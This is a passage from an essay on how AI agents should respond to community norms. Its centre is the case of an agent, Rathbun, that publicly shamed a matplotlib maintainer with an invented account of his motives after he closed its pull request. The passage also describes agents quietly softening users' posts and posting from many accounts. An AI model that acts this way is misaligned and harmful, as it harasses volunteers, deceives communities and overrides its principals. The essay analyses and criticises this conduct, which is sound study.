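Under Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* in November 2025, people who used AI as an aid had to understand their changes fully and be able to explain them. The guide did not mention agents working alone, and it described good first issues only as particularly suited to new contributors. By 23 February 2026, when Golin (2026) proposed that another software project copy the policy, the guide also prohibited posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. It is unclear whether the maintainers added this rule before or after Rathbun's request.

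Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, called the policy clear and blamed the people using AI for ignoring it. That is fair, because the November version already expected contributors to add something from their "personal competency". But an agent looking for an explicit ban might not have found one, and Rathbun could explain its change in some detail. Matplotlib's current guide is more explicit. It lists agents interacting directly with the project as an unacceptable use of AI, and maintainers close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues.

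Separate norms cover how to take a refusal, and they apply to people too. A contributor may ask why a maintainer turned down a patch, and may disagree with the answer. Other contributors expect them not to look into the maintainer's life, guess at his psychology and publish the result. Matplotlib's code of conduct requires respect, but it is less clear that such a code covers a post on somebody else's website. In his reply on the pull request, Shambaugh called the attack inappropriate in any context, whether or not there was a written policy.

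An agent bound only by stated rules would have had to accept that a maintainer can close a request, but it might have found no rule against writing about him on its own blog.

### Whether the complaint was right

The agent argued that maintainers should judge code on its merit, no matter who wrote it. The project had merged a 25 per cent speed-up by Shambaugh, while the agent's patch cut the time for one operation by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The agent concluded that only prejudice could explain the rejection.

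Matplotlib users benefit equally from faster code whether a person or an agent wrote it, and a project that turns away every agent will lose some good patches. This would have been a legitimate objection, because a maintainer could recognise it as a reason to change the policy even if he decided not to.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because this issue existed to teach a beginner. Prejudice means treating someone worse for an irrelevant reason, and whether a contributor will learn from a task is relevant when the task is meant for learning. An expert programmer who took the issue would also have defeated its purpose. Rathbun could reply that it was a beginner too, since it had written that it wanted more of these issues "to build experience with open-source workflows". Shambaugh thinks efforts to teach are wasted on "ephemeral" agents. He is probably right about what the project gets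 in return, because a human beginner may become a maintainer who reviews other people's work, while this agent kept its experience in files that its operator could delete.

The two percentages also don't show which patch had more merit. A small gain on an operation that people use constantly can matter more than a larger gain on a rare one. The maintainers later decided that the agent's improvement was too fragile and too machine-dependent to merge, which means that judging the code on its merit would have led to the same result. But they hadn't reached this view when Shambaugh closed the request, so it can't have justified closing it. Their later view is also a little awkward for them, since a beginner would have wasted time on the same issue.

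The agent's account of Shambaugh's motives can't be defended as dissent. He had given a reason for closing the request, and the agent had no evidence of a different one. Whether he was insecure also had no bearing on whether keeping easy issues for beginners was a good policy. Members can consider an objection to a norm and change the norm, but a volunteer can only deny an invented story about his feelings.

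Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This suggests that an agent can win support with a made-up story, so support doesn't show that it objected in an acceptable way.

### From asking to open refusal

An agent that thinks a norm is wrong should usually try these steps in order, because the early ones demand little of other people and are easy to undo:

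1. Ask what the norm is for. Rathbun needed only one comment to find out why the issue was for people.
2. State the disagreement once, where the community discusses such things, and keep to the norm instead of the person applying it.
3. Tell the principal, who may know more about the community or may want to take the matter up personally.
4. Decline to do what the norm requires, and explain why.
5. Leave.
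6. Break the norm openly.

If a norm requires the agent to wrong someone immediately, the agent should decline first and ask questions afterwards. If the objection will appear under its principal's name, the agent should also tell the principal before the second step. In other cases, the order of the steps fits the preference in Anthropic's constitution for cautious options over drastic ones.

Other agents may have the same objection, so an agent should first check whether someone has already made its point and speak only if it has something to add.

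A community may not want agents to object at all. Shambaugh asked agents not to comment on matplotlib's AI policy, which the maintainers were already debating. The people who run agents can still object, which makes the request less restrictive. An agent should respect it and take any objection directly to its principal. The request would be much harder to defend if the project also refused to listen to people.

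Rathbun could hardly have used the third step, because its operator had told it not to ask. Anyone who sends an agent into a community should be available when the community turns it down. Shambaugh similarly replied that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does there.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman compared two of these options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a company, club or country can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers who lose members learn that something is wrong but not what. They learn more from a complaint, but complaining takes more effort than leaving.

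Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways remained poor even though lorries competed with them. He thought the customers who cared most about the service, and would have complained most effectively, had switched to lorries. Loyalty can keep such customers around long enough to complain, and managers are more likely to listen if they know those customers could still leave.

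Leaving a project like matplotlib gives an agent little influence. Maintainers with too much to review won't miss patches they didn't ask for, so they may be relieved when the agent leaves. An agent that takes a customer's business elsewhere has more influence, but that influence comes from the customer's money.

Voice is a problem for the opposite reason, because complaining takes an agent almost no effort. If a member of the tool library spends an evening writing a careful letter about the one-tool limit, the others can tell that she minds. An agent can write the same letter in seconds, so the other members can't tell from its length and polish how much anyone cares, and can judge only the reasons in it. They will often take those reasons more seriously if the agent gives them to a principal who belongs to the community and chooses to repeat them.

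### Breaking a norm openly

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) discusses when people may openly break the law. He defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who commit it accept the legal penalty, which helps show that they are sincere and respect the law in general.

Rawls thought civil disobedience was normally justified only against serious and clear injustice, after ordinary appeals had failed. If several groups had equally good grounds, they might also have to limit their disobedience, because too much at once could undermine respect for the law. He was writing about citizens of a nearly just democracy, so his conditions apply to forums and code projects only by analogy.

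An agent can easily meet some of these conditions. It can act publicly by disclosing that it is an agent and whom it acts for, and it can make ordinary appeals before breaking a norm. It can also reserve open breaches for serious wrongs, which do not include losing a task meant for beginners.

Conscientiousness is harder to establish. Rathbun's "soul" document, the file that defined its personality, described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when that instruction had appeared, and the agent could edit the file. If one line of text can make an agent stubborn, people can't take its persistence as a sign of conviction.

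Accepting a penalty is even harder for an agent, because its operator can open another account if a moderator bans the first. The Shamblog describes such agents as untraceable and endlessly copyable, so the community has nobody to hold responsible. An agent also may not mind being penalized. Only a principal can reliably meet this condition, by agreeing to the breach beforehand and answering for it under a name the community knows. Without such a principal, an agent shouldn't break a norm to put pressure on a community.

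Rawls warned that if several groups with good grounds for civil disobedience all acted at once, serious disorder could follow. This concern is more pressing for agents because thousands of copies of one model could decide on the same day that the same norm is unjust. Their developer may therefore have to limit how many act on that judgment.

Rawls distinguished conscientious refusal from civil disobedience. A pacifist who won't fight may only want to avoid doing wrong, not to change the policy. An agent can refuse in the same way even if it faces no penalty. The tool library's agent would do so by openly refusing to ignore messages from newcomers with foreign names. The volunteers could still take over the inbox and ignore those messages themselves, but they would then be the ones doing wrong.

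### Speaking for a user with an unpopular view

An agent may also have to help a person who disagrees with a community. Suppose a town's residents use an online forum to discuss a plan to replace high street parking with a bus lane. The forum bans insults and advertising, but no rule limits which side people may take. Nearly everyone who posts opposes the plan, and people who defend it get downvotes and sarcastic replies. A nurse who takes the bus to her night shifts writes three paragraphs in favour and asks her agent to post them under her name.

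If the agent learns norms from sanctions, it may infer that members shouldn't defend the bus lane. It could then conform by turning her argument into a neutral question, adding an apology or waiting for a better moment. She might never find out that the forum's hostility had changed what she said.

The effect could grow if other people's agents did the same. Suppose eight supporters and 12 opponents would normally post once each, so 40 per cent of the posts are in favour. If agents hold back half of the supporters' posts, the share falls to 25 per cent (four of 16). The next agent then has even stronger evidence for the supposed norm. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a similar process among people. Those who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view seem rarer than it is.

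Supporters of following local norms by default can object that this agent has mistaken disagreement for a norm. Residents who argue against the bus lane aren't necessarily saying that the nurse shouldn't defend it. This is a good reply, but downvotes and sarcasm can signal either disagreement or a broken norm, and current models often misjudge why people sanction someone. A safer default would cover how she posts, such as keeping to the existing thread, but not the opinions she expresses.

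An agent bound only by stated rules and its user's instructions would post her text immediately, as she asked, though she might have wanted a warning about the replies. If she told the same agent to post her argument from 20 accounts and no rule prohibited it, the agent might do so, which would mislead everyone about how many people agreed with her.

An agent that applied a moral test would also post the nurse's defense of the bus lane. A norm against defending the lane would mainly protect the majority from hearing the other side of a question that affects the whole town, and bus users could reasonably reject it. But the agent has to test the norm, not her opinion. If it held back her post because its developer disliked bus lanes, it would silence her as the forum's regulars would.

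Some communities have good reasons to exclude a view. Members of a support forum for people recovering from alcohol addiction may not want anyone to argue that heavy drinking is harmless. The norm protects people who came for help, and anyone who holds this view can argue for it elsewhere. An agent should explain this to its user and suggest another place to post. The residents' forum is different because it is where the town discusses the plan.

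The nurse's agent should tell her once what reaction to expect and ask whether she still wants to post under her name. If she does, it should post what she wrote. She doesn't need to meet Rawls's conditions, because she isn't breaking a rule, and unlike Rathbun she is a member of the community who can answer for her words. If the forum doesn't allow agents to post, she can post it herself.

To test whether an agent silences its users, developers could give it the same text and instructions in two simulated forums, one friendly and one hostile, and compare what it posts. They should look for weaker claims, added apologies and delays that the user didn't request, and check whether the agent told the user about them.

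After posting, the agent should leave the replies to the nurse unless she asks for help. If it answered every critic within seconds while she was at work, her neighbours would spend the night arguing with her software instead of with her.
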